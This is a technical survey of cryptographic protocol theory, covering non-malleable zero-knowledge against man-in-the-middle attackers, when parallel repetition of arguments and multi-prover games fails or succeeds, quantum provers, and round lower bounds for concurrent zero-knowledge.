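A verifier might try to protect itself by rejecting any proof that repeats one given elsewhere. This is not enough, because an attacker can often alter the messages on the way. The protocol above shows how. Suppose that Alice proves she knows a root of m, and the attacker wants to prove that it knows a root of m′ = 4m. It passes on t and e unchanged, and doubles Alice's answer whenever e is 1. With n = 77, and with Alice's s = 10 and r = 12, one repetition goes like this:

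| | Alice proves to the attacker | The attacker proves to the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Number whose root the prover claims to know | 23 | 4 × 23 = 92, which leaves 15 |
| t | 67 | 67 |
| e | 1 | 1 |
| a | 43 | 2 × 43 = 86, which leaves 9 |
| Check | 43² and 67 × 23 both leave 1 | 9² and 67 × 15 both leave 4 |

The attacker does not know a square root of 15 modulo 77, and if n had hundreds of digits it could not find one. The attacker could also multiply t by another square and adjust the answer, so that neither t nor a would be the same in both sessions.

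*Non-Malleability*, a survey by Dwork and Naor, uses a game between Alice and Bob to show that secrecy does not guarantee independence. To produce a fair random bit, each is supposed to encrypt a random bit with a judge's public key. The judge decrypts both and announces 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ. With the encryption scheme that Goldwasser and Micali proposed, Bob can choose the result without knowing either bit. In that scheme, a ciphertext for 0 is a random square modulo n, and a ciphertext for 1 is a random square multiplied by a published non-square y. Bob can multiply Alice's ciphertext by a new random square to get a fresh encryption of the same bit, which makes the result 0. If he also multiplies by y, he gets an encryption of the opposite bit, which makes the result 1.

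A protocol could require Alice and Bob each to prove that they know their own bits, but Dwork and Naor note that Bob may be able to turn Alice's proof into one of his own, even if hers is a zero-knowledge proof of knowledge.

### Non-malleable zero-knowledge

Dolev, Dwork and Naor, in *Non-Malleable Cryptography*, first presented at a conference in 1991, defined encryption, commitments and zero-knowledge proofs that resist such changes. The conference version mentions bidding for contracts as an application. A firm that could turn a rival's sealed bid of 100 into one of 99 would win the contract without knowing the rival's price.

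For proofs, an attacker C sits between an honest prover and an honest verifier. In the left session C is the verifier, and in the right session C is the prover. C decides when each message goes out. A protocol is non-malleable zero-knowledge if for every efficient C there is an efficient simulator that receives only the statement x of the left session and produces two things:

- a simulated view of C in both sessions, which no efficient test can distinguish from a real one;
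- a witness for the statement x′ of the right session, whenever the verifier accepts x′ in that view and x′ is different from x.

The simulator works without the honest prover. If C can prove x′ with the left session running, the simulator can find a witness for x′ without it, so the left session did not help. A simulated record alone would not show this. (Dolev, Dwork and Naor worded the definition differently. This form comes from later papers.)

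The condition that x′ must differ from x is unavoidable. *Constant-Round Coin-Tossing With a Man in the Middle* (Barak, 2008, the corrected version of a 2002 paper) lists two strategies that no protocol can prevent. C can relay every message unchanged, which nobody can detect, or it can act honestly in each session independently of the other. A non-malleable protocol ensures that C gains nothing by doing anything else.

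So non-malleability alone does not stop the mafia fraud, in which the gang only relays messages. Adding identities to the proof can stop it. Suppose that Alice's card includes in the proof the name of the shop she believes she is paying. The restaurant then receives a proof that names the restaurant, but the jeweller expects one that names the jeweller. The gang would have to turn one into the other, which a non-malleable protocol prevents.

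### Tags and the order of messages

Designers put such a name into the protocol as a tag, a string attached to each session, and make the protocol run differently for different tags. The tag need not be a person's name, and Dolev and colleagues' schemes work even if users know nothing about the number or identity of the others.

Their encryption scheme shows how this is possible. The public key contains many pairs of encryption keys. For each message, the sender creates a new secret signing key and a matching public checking key, and uses the checking key as the tag. Each bit of the tag selects one encryption key from the corresponding pair. The sender encrypts the message under every selected key, adds a one-message proof that all the ciphertexts contain the same message, and signs the result. If the attacker keeps the tag, it cannot sign a changed message. If it changes the tag, at least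 one bit selects a different key, and the attacker needs a ciphertext under a key that the sender did not use for this message.

In an interactive proof, the tag can determine the order of the messages. The 1991 protocol has a block of messages for each bit of the tag, and the order within a block depends on whether the bit is 0 or 1. Where the tags of the two sessions differ, C cannot keep the sessions synchronized. At some point the verifier on the right asks a question that the left prover's next messages don't answer, and C has to answer it alone. An extractor can rewind C to just before this question, ask a different one, and combine the two answers into a witness, without asking the honest prover to repeat anything. One such block is enough, even though C may succeed in altering the others.

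A 1,000-bit tag would require 1,000 blocks one after another. Dolev and colleagues avoid this by replacing it with 1,000 short tags, each giving a position in the long tag and the bit at that position. The position takes ten bits and its value one, so each short tag needs only 11 blocks, and the parties handle all the short tags in parallel. The number of rounds therefore grows with the logarithm of the long tag's length. If two long tags differ, at least one short tag on the right does not occur on the left.

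### Constant rounds

In 2002, Barak reduced the number of rounds to a constant. One-message non-malleable proofs and commitments already existed for a setting in which a trusted dealer gives everyone the same random string. Barak had the prover and the verifier generate the string themselves by tossing coins, and then use one of these protocols.

C takes part in both coin tosses, so it can always make the right string independent of the left one by ignoring the left session. Barak therefore considered a dealer who draws two independent strings and lets C look at both. The left session uses the first string, and C chooses whether the right session uses the same string or the second one. The existing one-message proofs remain non-malleable in this setting. Barak then only needed a coin-tossing protocol that effectively limits C to these two choices. The security proof uses the attacker's program,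 and the resulting protocol is an argument.

Barak proved most of this for an attacker who keeps the two sessions in step and sends each message on as soon as it arrives. He considers this schedule in some sense the hardest to design against, because the attacker always has the most recent message from the other side. He also gave a general method for turning a commitment or zero-knowledge scheme that resists such an attacker into one that resists every schedule. With only one session on each side, controlling the schedule gives the attacker little extra power.

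In March 2005, Barak found and corrected an error in his proof for attackers that receive advice for each input length. By then, Rafael Pass and Alon Rosen had published another constant-round construction. Like Barak's, it uses the attacker's program, but its analysis is simpler and it needs weaker assumptions.

Both constructions assume collision-resistant hash functions. *Constant-round Non-Malleable Commitments from Any One-Way Function* (Lin and Pass, 2010) removed this assumption, and its commitments yield constant-round non-malleable zero-knowledge arguments for all of NP from one-way functions. *Constant round non-malleable protocols using one way functions* (Goyal, 2011) obtained the same result with a different method. According to *Textbook Non-Malleable Commitments*, the security proofs of both are black-box.

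In 2014, Goyal, Silas Richelson, Rosen and Margarita Vald reduced the number of rounds to four, again with one-way functions. No protocol with a black-box simulator can use fewer for problems outside BPP, because the three-round bound applies here too. Protection against one attacker between two sessions therefore requires no more rounds or assumptions than the best zero-knowledge arguments.

The amount of computation is a separate problem. *A New Approach to Efficient Non-Malleable Zero-Knowledge* (2022) states that no efficient non-malleable commitments were previously known without public-key assumptions, such as those behind the Diffie–Hellman key exchange. Constructions from weaker assumptions required proofs about very large circuits.

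### Many sessions on both sides

An attacker on a network may be the verifier in hundreds of sessions and the prover in hundreds of others. Concurrent non-malleable zero-knowledge requires a simulator that receives the statements of all the left sessions, and produces the attacker's view of everything together with a witness for each statement that the attacker proves on the right. The first protocol to achieve this without a trusted party or shared string came from Barak, Prabhakaran and Sahai (2006), in *Concurrent Non-Malleable Zero Knowledge*. In outline, it has five stages:

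1. The verifier commits to a random string σ and to many ways of splitting σ into shares. The prover sends a series of random challenges, and the verifier opens some of the shares in reply, but never enough to reveal σ.
2. The prover commits to a string of zeros and proves that it knows the contents.
3. The verifier reveals σ.
4. The prover commits to its witness with a non-malleable commitment.
5. The prover shows, without revealing which, that the commitment in stage 4 contains a valid witness or the one in stage 2 contains σ.

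The simulator plays the provers in the left sessions. It rewinds the attacker during stage 1 until it has seen enough shares to compute σ, then commits to σ in stage 2, which lets it finish without a witness. In the right sessions, the attacker learns σ only after stage 2, so it has to commit to a real witness in stage 4, and the simulator extracts the witness from that commitment. The commitment has to be non-malleable because the attacker also sees the simulator's commitments, which contain no witness, and could otherwise base its own on them.

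The simulator rewinds the attacker while the non-malleable commitments are in progress, and an attacker that could rewind honest parties would always be able to break these commitments. Barak and colleagues therefore had to show that their particular rewinding schedule does not break the commitments, and that the rewinding needed to extract witnesses still works when combined with it.

Pass and Rosen had shown in 2005 that their commitments stay non-malleable in many simultaneous sessions. That guarantee covers only the stage in which parties commit, so it does not carry over to an ordinary zero-knowledge protocol that uses these commitments, because parties must also open them there. Barak and colleagues add that it would have been surprising if this construction had worked, because it would have been the first constant-round protocol that stays zero-knowledge in arbitrarily many concurrent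 sessions.

Their protocol is an argument rather than a proof. It takes about n rounds for security parameter n, ignoring logarithmic factors, if one-to-one one-way functions exist, and slightly more than log n rounds if collision-resistant hash functions exist. Lin, Pass and colleagues (2010), in *Concurrent Non-Malleable Zero Knowledge Proofs*, achieved the same protection with a proof in slightly more than log n rounds, assuming collision-resistant hash functions. They also reduced arguments based on one-way functions to slightly more than log n rounds. Concurrent zero-knowledge with black-box simulation needs about that many rounds even without non-malleability.

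These results assume that the honest parties' statements and witnesses are fixed before the first session starts, though the attacker may choose its own statements as it goes along. They don't cover a company that decides which claim to prove next after seeing how the last session went. Yehuda Lindell proved in 2004 that no protocol without set-up can be concurrently non-malleable if honest provers choose what to prove based on the results of earlier sessions.

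Even when the inputs are fixed in advance, some tasks cannot be done securely in many concurrent sessions. Barak and colleagues proved this for a combination of zero-knowledge proofs and oblivious transfer, in which Bob learns one of Alice's two bits and Alice does not learn which. For any zero-knowledge protocol, one can design a second protocol that leaks a secret when the two run at the same time. Barak and colleagues rewrote this second protocol as an encrypted circuit whose keys the attacker collects by oblivious transfer. The honest parties then take part only in proofs and transfers, without running the second protocol, and the attacker still learns the secret with probability close to 1.

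## When repeating a protocol in parallel fails to reduce cheating (1991–2026)

Running copies of a protocol in parallel makes zero-knowledge harder to keep. Designers accept this because the copies are supposed to lower the soundness error, which is the probability that a cheating prover gets a false statement accepted. In an interactive proof, if one copy has error at most e, the probability of cheating successfully in all k parallel copies is at most e^k, the same as for k copies in sequence. Twenty copies of a protocol with error 1/2 have an error of about one in a million. In an argument, where the prover has limited computing power, parallel copies may not lower the error at all. With several provers who cannot talk to one another, the error can fall much more slowly than e^k.

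### Why it works for proofs

László Babai and Shlomo Moran proved the result for public-coin protocols, and Goldreich proved it for all interactive proofs. One proof works backwards from the end of the conversation. The value at any point in a session is the probability that the verifier accepts if the prover plays as well as possible from then on. At the start, the value is at most e. The claim is that, at every point, the value of k parallel copies is the product of the k separate values.

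- At the end, each verifier's remaining secrets are independent of the others', so the probability that all k accept is the product of the k separate probabilities.
- When the verifiers are about to send messages, the value is an average over those messages. The messages are independent, so the average of the product is the product of the averages.
- When the prover is about to reply, it chooses k messages to maximise a product of k numbers, each of which depends on only one of the messages. It can do no better than maximise each number separately. If the best replies in two copies lead to values of 0.6 and 0.5, no joint choice beats 0.3.

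The product therefore holds all the way back to the start, where it is at most e^k.

This calculation assumes that the prover can find the best reply in each copy unaided, which may take unlimited computing power. A prover with limited power may be unable to find a good reply in one copy by itself, but a message from another copy may supply one.

### Playing two verifiers against each other

In 1997, Mihir Bellare, Russell Impagliazzo and Moni Naor built a four-round protocol for which parallel repetition fails to reduce cheating. *Parallel Repetition of Computationally Sound Protocols Revisited* (Pietrzak and Wikström, 2012) gives a slightly modified version. Both parties know a public key, and the honest prover also holds the matching secret key.

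1. The verifier picks a random bit b, encrypts it and sends the ciphertext B.
2. The prover decrypts B, encrypts the same bit with fresh randomness and sends the new ciphertext C.
3. The verifier reveals b and the random string it used to encrypt it.
4. The prover reveals its own bit and random string.

The verifier accepts if C is an encryption of b and C differs from B. A prover without the secret key has to send C before it learns b. The encryption is non-malleable, so the prover cannot turn B into a different encryption of the same bit. It has to guess b, so the soundness error of one copy is 1/2 plus a negligible amount.

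A cheating prover facing two copies answers each verifier with the other verifier's ciphertext:

| Step | First copy | Second copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Verifier sends | B₁, which encrypts b₁ | B₂, which encrypts b₂ |
| 2. Prover sends | B₂ | B₁ |
| 3. Verifier reveals | b₁ and its random string | b₂ and its random string |
| 4. Prover reveals | b₂ and its random string | b₁ and its random string |
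| Verifier accepts if | b₂ = b₁ | b₁ = b₂ |

Both verifiers accept if the two bits are equal, which happens with probability 1/2. If the copies were independent, the error would be 1/4. The prover does not know either bit when it sends its ciphertexts, but it is right in both copies or wrong in both because it sends each verifier the other's ciphertext. Non-malleable encryption does not help because the prover relays the ciphertexts unchanged, and each verifier checks only that C differs from its own ciphertext.

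The trick does not work in sequence, because the prover has to commit itself in the first copy before the second verifier sends B₂. Sequential repetition lowers the error of every argument exponentially, as long as the verifier has no long-term secret.

In the version that Bellare and his co-authors designed for k copies, the prover sends k − 1 ciphertexts in step 2, and their bits must add up to b modulo 2. The cheating prover sends each verifier the ciphertexts that the other verifiers sent. All k verifiers accept if their bits have an even sum, and all reject otherwise. So 100 copies of the version for k = 100 still have an error of 1/2.

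### Verifiers with a secret key

If the verifier does hold a long-term secret, parallel repetition can increase the error. Bellare and his co-authors give an example in which the verifier knows the two prime factors of a public number. The verifier tosses a coin, sends the factors to the prover if the coin shows heads, and accepts if the prover sends them back. A cheating prover passes one copy with probability 1/2. In ten parallel copies, it learns the factors unless all ten coins show tails, so it passes all ten with probability 1,023/1,024. Sequential repetition does not lower the error here either, because a prover that passes the first copy already knows the factors and can pass the rest.

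Pietrzak and Wikström found a protocol that becomes safer when repeated in sequence but useless when repeated in parallel. The verifier encrypts a random bit and sends the ciphertext. The prover may send back any other ciphertext for the verifier to decrypt, and the verifier accepts if the prover then names the original bit. A cheating prover passes one copy with probability 1/2 and k copies in sequence with probability about 2^−k. In parallel, it can send the first verifier the second verifier's ciphertext, the second verifier the third's, and so on, and send the last verifier the first's. Each verifier then decrypts another verifier's bit, so the prover almost certainly passes every copy.

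### A protocol that no number of copies improves

Bellare and his co-authors needed a different protocol for each number of copies k, with messages that grow in proportion to k. This left open whether enough copies would always lower the error of a fixed protocol. They also gave a protocol with fixed-length messages whose error does not fall under any polynomial number of copies, but only when the parties can consult an oracle. The oracle result rules out any general proof that repetition lowers error if the proof treats the cheating prover as a black box, but not if it uses the prover's program.

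In 2007, Pietrzak and Wikström presented a fixed eight-round protocol that needs no oracle and lets the prover choose k. Instead of sending the k − 1 ciphertexts, the prover sends a short hash of the list, then gives a universal argument that it knows a list with this hash. A universal argument is a short proof about a long computation, and the work of checking it hardly depends on the computation's length. The prover shows in the same way that it can open the ciphertexts. The verifier's work therefore stays small however many copies a cheating prover links together.

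The verifier now picks a number from 0 to 16 instead of a bit, and the prover's numbers and the verifier's must add up to a multiple of 17. One copy has a soundness error of at most 3/4. When any polynomial number of copies run in parallel, the cheating prover still succeeds with probability about 1/17, the chance that the verifiers' numbers add up to a multiple of 17.

The choice of 17 comes from the security proof for a single copy. Pietrzak and Wikström turn a prover that succeeds with probability δ into an algorithm that guesses the encrypted number with probability close to δ²/8. The loss arises because they have to extract the hidden list from the prover's short proofs. With δ = 3/4, the algorithm guesses correctly with probability about 0.070, compared with about 0.059 for blind guessing among 17 numbers, so the prover would break the encryption. If the encrypted value were a bit,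 blind guessing would succeed half the time, so a guarantee of 0.070 would not show that the encryption was broken.

This protocol shows that the prover knows a secret key, not that a statement is true. To get an argument that a statement is true, Pietrzak and Wikström first replace the encryption with non-malleable commitments, so that nobody needs a key. Then they let the prover choose between this protocol and an ordinary proof of the statement. An honest prover always chooses the ordinary proof, but a cheating prover can choose the flawed protocol, so the combination has the same errors of 3/4 and 1/17.

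The result assumes hash functions that stay collision-resistant and commitments that stay non-malleable against attackers with slightly more than polynomial time. In 2012, it was still unknown whether a single protocol with four to seven rounds could resist parallel repetition for every polynomial number of copies without an oracle.

### Turning a cheater against many copies into a cheater against one

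To prove that repetition works for a class of arguments, one converts a prover that cheats in all k copies with small probability ε into a prover that cheats in one copy with large probability. If a single copy is sound enough to rule out the second prover, the first cannot exist.

For public-coin arguments, *An Efficient Parallel Repetition Theorem*, by Håstad, Pass and colleagues, converts a prover B that cheats in k parallel copies into a prover A that faces one real verifier.

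1. A picks one of the k copies at random. The real verifier will play that copy, and A will play the other k − 1 verifiers itself.
2. When the real verifier sends a message, A passes it to B in the chosen copy. It then plays all k copies to the end with random coins, rewinds B and tries again, until it finds a run in which all k verifiers accept.
3. A keeps the other verifiers' next messages from that run and sends the real verifier B's reply in the chosen copy. It repeats steps 2 and 3 for every exchange.

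A can do this because anyone can toss a public-coin verifier's future coins and see whether it would accept. If the real verifier's messages also came from successful runs, A would always win. But the real verifier sends uniformly random messages, and the messages in successful runs might be distributed differently.

Raz's lemma, which Pass, Tseng and Wikström also used for public-coin protocols, limits the difference. Suppose B succeeds with probability 1/1,000, or about 2^−10. Knowing that a run succeeded gives at most about 10 bits of information in total about the verifiers' messages in all the copies. With 100,000 copies, that averages 0.0001 bits per copy, which shifts the distribution in a randomly chosen copy by at most about √0.0001 = 0.01 in each exchange. Over five exchanges the shifts add up to 0.05, so A cheats the real verifier about 95% of the time. If the protocol has a soundness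 error of 0.9, no prover can cheat that often, so B cannot exist. A has to choose its copy at random because the shift might be concentrated in a few copies.

Rafael Pass and Muthuramakrishnan Venkitasubramaniam had proved a similar theorem for a constant number of rounds, using a method whose running time multiplied with each round. Håstad and colleagues avoid this growth, so their theorem covers any polynomial number of rounds. It also covers a prover that interleaves the copies in any order. Kai-Min Chung and Feng-Hao Liu then improved the analysis to show that the error falls at the best possible rate, from δ for one copy to δ^k for k copies.

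The attack on Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor's protocol cannot work with public coins. It requires the other verifier's message to contain something the prover could not have made itself, but a public-coin verifier sends only random strings, which the prover can generate by tossing its own coins.

Bellare and his co-authors proved in the same 1997 paper that private coins are also safe if the protocol has at most three rounds. The verifier in such a protocol speaks only once before it decides, so it never reveals anything in response to a message that the prover has copied from elsewhere. In the conversion, A cannot see whether the real verifier would accept, so it guesses that it would if many of the other verifiers do. A can check those because it plays them itself and knows their coins.

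### A verifier that sometimes stops early

For private-coin arguments with more rounds, a small change to the verifier lets parallel repetition reduce cheating. Haitner's *A Parallel Repetition Theorem for Any Interactive Argument* modifies the verifier so that, after each of the m exchanges, it stops and accepts with probability 1/(2m) and otherwise continues as before.

This makes a single copy easier to cheat. In the four-round protocol above, m is 2, so the verifier stops after each exchange with probability 1/4. It completes both exchanges with probability (3/4)² = 0.5625. If it used to catch a cheater half the time, it now catches one about 28% of the time. In general, the probability of catching a cheater falls by no more than half.

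But the change defeats the attack. With 100 copies, the cheating prover sends each verifier the ciphertexts of the 99 others and relies on every verifier to reveal its bit. If even one verifier stops just before doing so, the prover cannot open that verifier's ciphertext, and all the verifiers still running reject. The probability that none of the 100 stops at that point is (3/4)^100, less than one in a trillion.

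Haitner's theorem covers every attack, and its proof also depends on the early stops. The converted prover A must estimate how likely B is to succeed from a given point, but it cannot simulate the real verifier without knowing that verifier's private coins. It therefore assumes that the real verifier stops after the current exchange, which is easy to simulate because a stopped verifier sends nothing more and accepts.

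This would give a wrong estimate if B's success depended on that verifier continuing. But if B depended on many verifiers continuing, say 40, then with enough copies at least one of them would almost certainly stop in any real run, and B would almost always fail. A prover that succeeds with noticeable probability can therefore depend on only a few verifiers, and a randomly chosen one is unlikely to be among them.

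The bound on cheating falls more slowly than it does for public-coin protocols. In Haitner's original bound, the exponent is proportional to k/m⁴, where k is the number of copies and m is the number of exchanges, so a protocol with twice as many exchanges needs 16 times as many copies for the same guarantee.

Several of these theorems also cover a verifier that accepts if at least t of the k copies succeed. Designers need this rule if the honest prover sometimes fails. An honest prover that passes each copy 90% of the time would pass all 100 copies less than once in 30,000 attempts.

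### Cheating with a quantum computer

All the conversions above rewind B to an earlier state, but a quantum computer's state can't in general be copied, and measuring the computer's answer can destroy that state. Huang and Kalai (2025), in *Parallel Repetition for Post-Quantum Arguments*, proved that parallel repetition still reduces cheating by quantum provers in public-coin arguments where the verifier and all the messages remain classical.

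An existing technique can repair B's state after a measurement so that B is about as likely to succeed as before, but the repaired state may differ from the original. It might hold a record of the message A just tried, and B could then fail whenever it receives the real verifier's message again, while still doing well on random messages. Huang and Kalai prevent this by sending B many dummy messages. B's memory holds a limited number of quantum bits, so after enough dummies it can keep almost nothing about the real message. The method depends on how much memory B has, but on no other details of how B works.

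For a protocol with m messages and soundness error s, the error of k copies is at most about 2^(−c(1−s)²k/m²) for some constant c, plus a negligible amount. With s = 1/2 and ten messages, the exponent is −ck/400, so unless c is large, it takes hundreds of copies to make this bound small. For three-message arguments, the bound does not have the m² in the denominator, even if the verifier's coins are private. John Bostanci, Luowen Qian, Nicholas Spooner and Henry Yuen had already shown in 2024 that repetition also works for three-message protocols in which the verifier may be quantum as well.

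Huang and Kalai left open the case of longer private-coin protocols. They pointed out that one would have to modify these protocols before proving a parallel repetition theorem for them, for example as Haitner did, because the classical counterexamples still apply. *Tight Post-Quantum Parallel Repetition for Private-Coin Arguments* (2026) addresses this case.

### Two provers who cannot talk

In another kind of protocol, the verifier questions two provers separately. The provers can agree on a strategy beforehand but cannot communicate once the questions arrive. They have unlimited computing power, so they are limited only by not knowing each other's questions. Such a protocol is called a game, and its value is the highest probability with which the provers can make the verifier accept.

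Uriel Feige found in 1991 that the players' best chance of winning a game need not fall when the verifier plays two copies at once. In his game, the verifier sends Alice a random bit x and Bob an independent random bit y. Each must reply with a name and a bit. The reply "Alice, 0" means that Alice received 0. They win if they give the same reply and it is true.

Alice and Bob can win half the time if Alice always reports her own bit and Bob guesses it. To do better, a fixed strategy would have to win on at least three of the four possible pairs (x, y), for example (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). To win on the first two pairs, Bob must give the same reply to both of his bits. To win on the third as well, Alice must give that reply to both of hers. But no single reply, such as "Alice, 0", is true for all three pairs, because x and y both vary among them. The value is therefore 1/2.

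For two games at once, Alice receives x₁ and x₂, and Bob receives y₁ and y₂. They can use this strategy:

- In the first game, Alice replies "Alice, x₁" and Bob replies "Alice, y₂".
- In the second game, Alice replies "Bob, x₁" and Bob replies "Bob, y₂".

If x₁ = y₂, all the replies are correct and the provers win both games. This happens half the time, so the value of two games is also 1/2. As in the attack with swapped ciphertexts, a single coincidence wins both games. Pietrzak and Wikström observe that Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor's protocol can be restated as a two-prover game with the same defect.

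Further copies do lower the value. In 20 games, the players can use the strategy on ten pairs and win them all with probability 2^−10, about one in a thousand. If they played each game separately, they would win them all about once in a million tries. Raz proved in the 1990s that if a two-player game has a value v below 1, the value of n copies is at most v^(αn), where α is a positive number that depends only on the game. With v = 1/2 and α = 0.01, 1,000 copies lower this bound to 2^−10. The number α can shrink as the messages get longer, and this is unavoidable. The dependence on message length was also a reason to doubt that the 1997 counterexample settled the matter for arguments, since its messages grew with the number of copies. Pietrzak and Wikström's fixed protocol removed that doubt for eight-round arguments.

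Raz's theorem also has uses outside cryptography. Braverman and Minzer (2026) recall in *Parallel Repetition for k-Player XOR Games* that an efficient procedure can turn a logical formula into a two-player game whose value is 1 if the formula is satisfiable and at most 0.99 if it is not. Parallel repetition turns this small gap into a large one without adding players or rounds.

Two provers who share entangled quantum particles can coordinate their answers better, though they still cannot send messages. *Succinct Perfect Zero-knowledge for MIP* (2025) relies on two theorems for this case. In general, the value falls only polynomially with the number of copies. It falls exponentially in projection games, where one prover's answer leaves the other only one acceptable answer. Parallel repetition also preserves zero-knowledge in these games.

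### Three or more provers

With three or more players, the general theorem is far weaker. According to *Multiplayer Parallel Repetition Is the Same as High-Dimensional Extremal Combinatorics* (2025), the only known bound for all games is that n copies have a value of at most 1/α(n), where α is the inverse Ackermann function. Because α grows without limit, the value goes to zero, but α stays below 5 for any number of copies anyone could run. A strong theorem for a certain class of multiplayer games would also give new lower bounds on the running time of some Turing machines, which suggests it will be hard to prove.

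A three-player game named GHZ illustrates the difficulty. The verifier picks 000, 011, 101 or 110 at random and sends one bit to each player. Each player answers with a bit, and they win if the sum of their answers is even for 000 or odd for the other three. If all the players always answer 1, they win three times out of four. They cannot win every time, because over the four cases each player's answer to 0 is counted twice and so is their answer to 1. The sum of all the answers is therefore even, but the required sums add up to an odd number.

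In the three-player GHZ game, each player's question is a bit and the three bits have an even sum, so any two determine the third. The methods that work for two players extend well only to connected games, in which one can get from any combination of questions to any other by changing one player's question at a time. GHZ is not connected, because changing a single bit makes the sum odd. *An Analytical Approach to Parallel Repetition via CSP Inverse Theorems* (2025) lists an exponential decline in the chance of winning every repetition for connected games, but only a polynomial one for three-player games with binary questions in general.

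In October 2026, Braverman and Minzer proved an exponential decline for every XOR game with any number of players and a value below 1. In an XOR game, the answers are numbers modulo a prime p, and the verifier checks only whether their sum equals a target that depends on the questions. The GHZ game is an example with p = 2. An earlier result had covered some XOR games with three players.

Braverman and Minzer's proof generalises the even-and-odd contradiction in GHZ. It looks for a list of question combinations, each with a plus or minus sign, in which every player's questions cancel in neighbouring pairs but the targets do not add up to zero. Some games have no such list even though their value is below 1. They therefore first convert the game into one with twice as many players, which is at least as easy to win for any number of copies and always has such a list. They then apply the Cauchy–Schwarz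 inequality repeatedly, eliminating a group of players each time, until only the inconsistent targets remain. The same inequalities hold for n copies at once, and each copy contributes a factor below 1. They report that ChatGPT 6 helped find the quantum literature behind this approach and proved a version of the result, which led them to the key lemma.

### Provers who compete

Two provers can also argue opposite sides, one claiming that the statement is true and the other that it is false. Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian showed in 1997 that a verifier can then decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, by asking each prover one private question and receiving one answer from each.

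If the provers have unlimited computing power, the product rule for interactive proofs also applies to parallel copies. Suppose an honest prover can win one session with probability at least 0.9, whatever its opponent does. In k parallel sessions, the honest prover plays each one separately with fresh coins. The opponent then effectively faces a single verifier, made up of the original verifier and the honest prover, whose copies are independent. It therefore wins any given set of j sessions with probability at most 0.1^j.

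The verifier should decide by majority, because an honest prover would win all 21 sessions only about 11% of the time. The opponent needs at least 11 wins for a majority. There are 352,716 ways to choose 11 sessions out of 21, so it succeeds with probability at most 352,716 × 0.1^11, or about 3.5 in a million.

The argument holds only if the opponent gains nothing from seeing the other sessions. If the opponent has limited computing power, as AI debaters do, the honest prover's messages in one session may help the opponent in another, just as the verifier's ciphertexts helped the cheating prover in Bellare, Impagliazzo and Naor's protocol.

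## How many rounds concurrent zero-knowledge needs (1998–2002)

In parallel repetition, all copies of the protocol run in lockstep. On the internet nobody synchronizes the sessions, so an attacker can advance some while delaying others, then use what it learns from the first group in the second.

### One prover, many verifiers

Dwork, Naor and Sahai, in *Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* (first presented in 1998), pointed out that interleaved sessions remain proofs but may stop being zero-knowledge. In the definition that grew out of their work, a single attacker V\* plays all the verifiers and may open any number of sessions with independent copies of the prover. It attaches a session number to each of its messages, so it alone determines the order in which the sessions advance. Its view consists of its own coin tosses and every message of every session. A protocol is concurrent zero-knowledge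 if every efficient V\* has an efficient simulator whose output, for every true statement, no efficient test can distinguish from this view.

In the black-box version, Rosen allows a separate simulator for each polynomial bound on the number of sessions. The simulated view has to contain every session V\* opens, so no simulator with a fixed time limit could handle every V\*. The designer must still fix the protocol before anyone chooses the bound, so the same protocol has to withstand n sessions, n² sessions or any other polynomial number, where n is the security parameter.

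Separate sessions are also harder to handle than parallel copies inside one session. In Goldreich and Kahan's five-round proof, the prover abandons all k copies if the verifier refuses to open one of its commitments. Provers in different sessions do not coordinate, so a verifier that refuses to answer in one session can continue in the others.

### The nested schedule

Dwork and her co-authors described an order of messages that defeats the usual simulator. Take a four-round protocol in which the verifier commits to its questions (message 1), the prover sends locked boxes (2), the verifier reveals the questions (3) and the prover opens the boxes they ask for (4). With three sessions, A, B and C, the order is

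A1, A2, B1, B2, C1, C2, C3, C4, B3, B4, A3, A4.

V\* follows the protocol in each session, with two changes. First, it computes its coin tosses for a session by applying a hash function to everything that happened before that session started. Second, if any session ends without convincing it, V\* stops all of them.

The simulator can handle session C as it would a single session, using dummy boxes to learn the questions and then rewinding, which takes two passes. It then receives session B's questions in message B3, goes back to B2 and sends new boxes. V\* computes its coins for session C from a history that includes these boxes, so it now asks different questions there, and the simulator has to go through session C twice more before it reaches B3 again. Rewinding session A repeats all of this, for a total of eight passes through session C.

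If W(m) is the work, in passes, for m nested sessions, then W(m) ≥ 2·W(m − 1) and W(1) = 2, so W(n) ≥ 2^n. Forty sessions therefore require at least 10^12 passes. A computer doing a million passes a second would need about 13 days for forty sessions and about 38 billion years for eighty, while the attacker only has to open eighty connections.

### Four rounds are too few, and so are seven

The nested schedule shows that one particular simulator is too slow. Kilian, Rackoff and Petrank (2005, first presented in 1998) proved in *Lower Bounds For Concurrent Zero Knowledge* that no black-box simulator can handle concurrent sessions of a four-round proof or argument for a problem unless the problem is in BPP.

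The proof turns the simulator into a decision procedure, as Goldreich and Krawczyk did for three rounds. The procedure runs the simulator on a statement x against the nested V\* with a randomly chosen hash function, and accepts x if the output is a record in which every session accepts. When x is true, the real prover would convince V\* in every session, so the simulator must also output such a record.

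Suppose the simulator still succeeds when the statement x is false. Each time it reaches the opening of a session with a new history, V\* uses new coins, and we count this as a new start of the session. Suppose also that the simulator brings some start to an accepting end without ever getting two answers from V\* at the same point. Then a cheating prover can run the simulator by itself, guess which start this will be, and pass that start's messages to the real verifier, which accepts if the guess is right. The simulator makes only polynomially many starts, so this happens often enough to break soundness.

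The simulator can avoid this only by rewinding every start that it completes. The outermost session then has two continuations, each containing a full nest of n − 1 sessions whose starts the simulator must also rewind. This takes at least 2^(n−1) steps, so an efficient simulator has at most a negligible probability of succeeding on a false statement.

With more rounds, the simulator can choose where to rewind each session, and it can pick the gap between messages where the attacker has placed the fewest other sessions. Rosen, in *A Note on the Round-Complexity of Concurrent Zero-Knowledge* (2000), found a schedule that makes both gaps of a seven-round protocol expensive. With 1,000 sessions, it works roughly like this:

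1. One hundred outer sessions exchange their first three messages, each finishing them before the next begins.
2. One hundred inner sessions run from start to finish.
3. The outer sessions exchange two more messages.
4. The remaining 800 sessions run from start to finish.
5. The outer sessions exchange their last messages.

The inner sessions in steps 2 and 4 follow the same pattern on a smaller scale. If the simulator rewinds even one outer session across step 4, it has to simulate 800 sessions twice. If it never does, it must rewind all 100 outer sessions across step 2. Rewinding one of them changes the starting history of every later outer session, so the simulator must handle them one at a time and simulate the 100 inner sessions at least 100 times. Either way, the total over all levels of the schedule grows faster than any polynomial. Black-box concurrent zero-knowledge for problems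 outside BPP therefore takes at least eight rounds. This ruled out two candidates, Goldreich and Kahan's proof and a six-round perfect zero-knowledge argument.

### A verifier that sometimes refuses to answer

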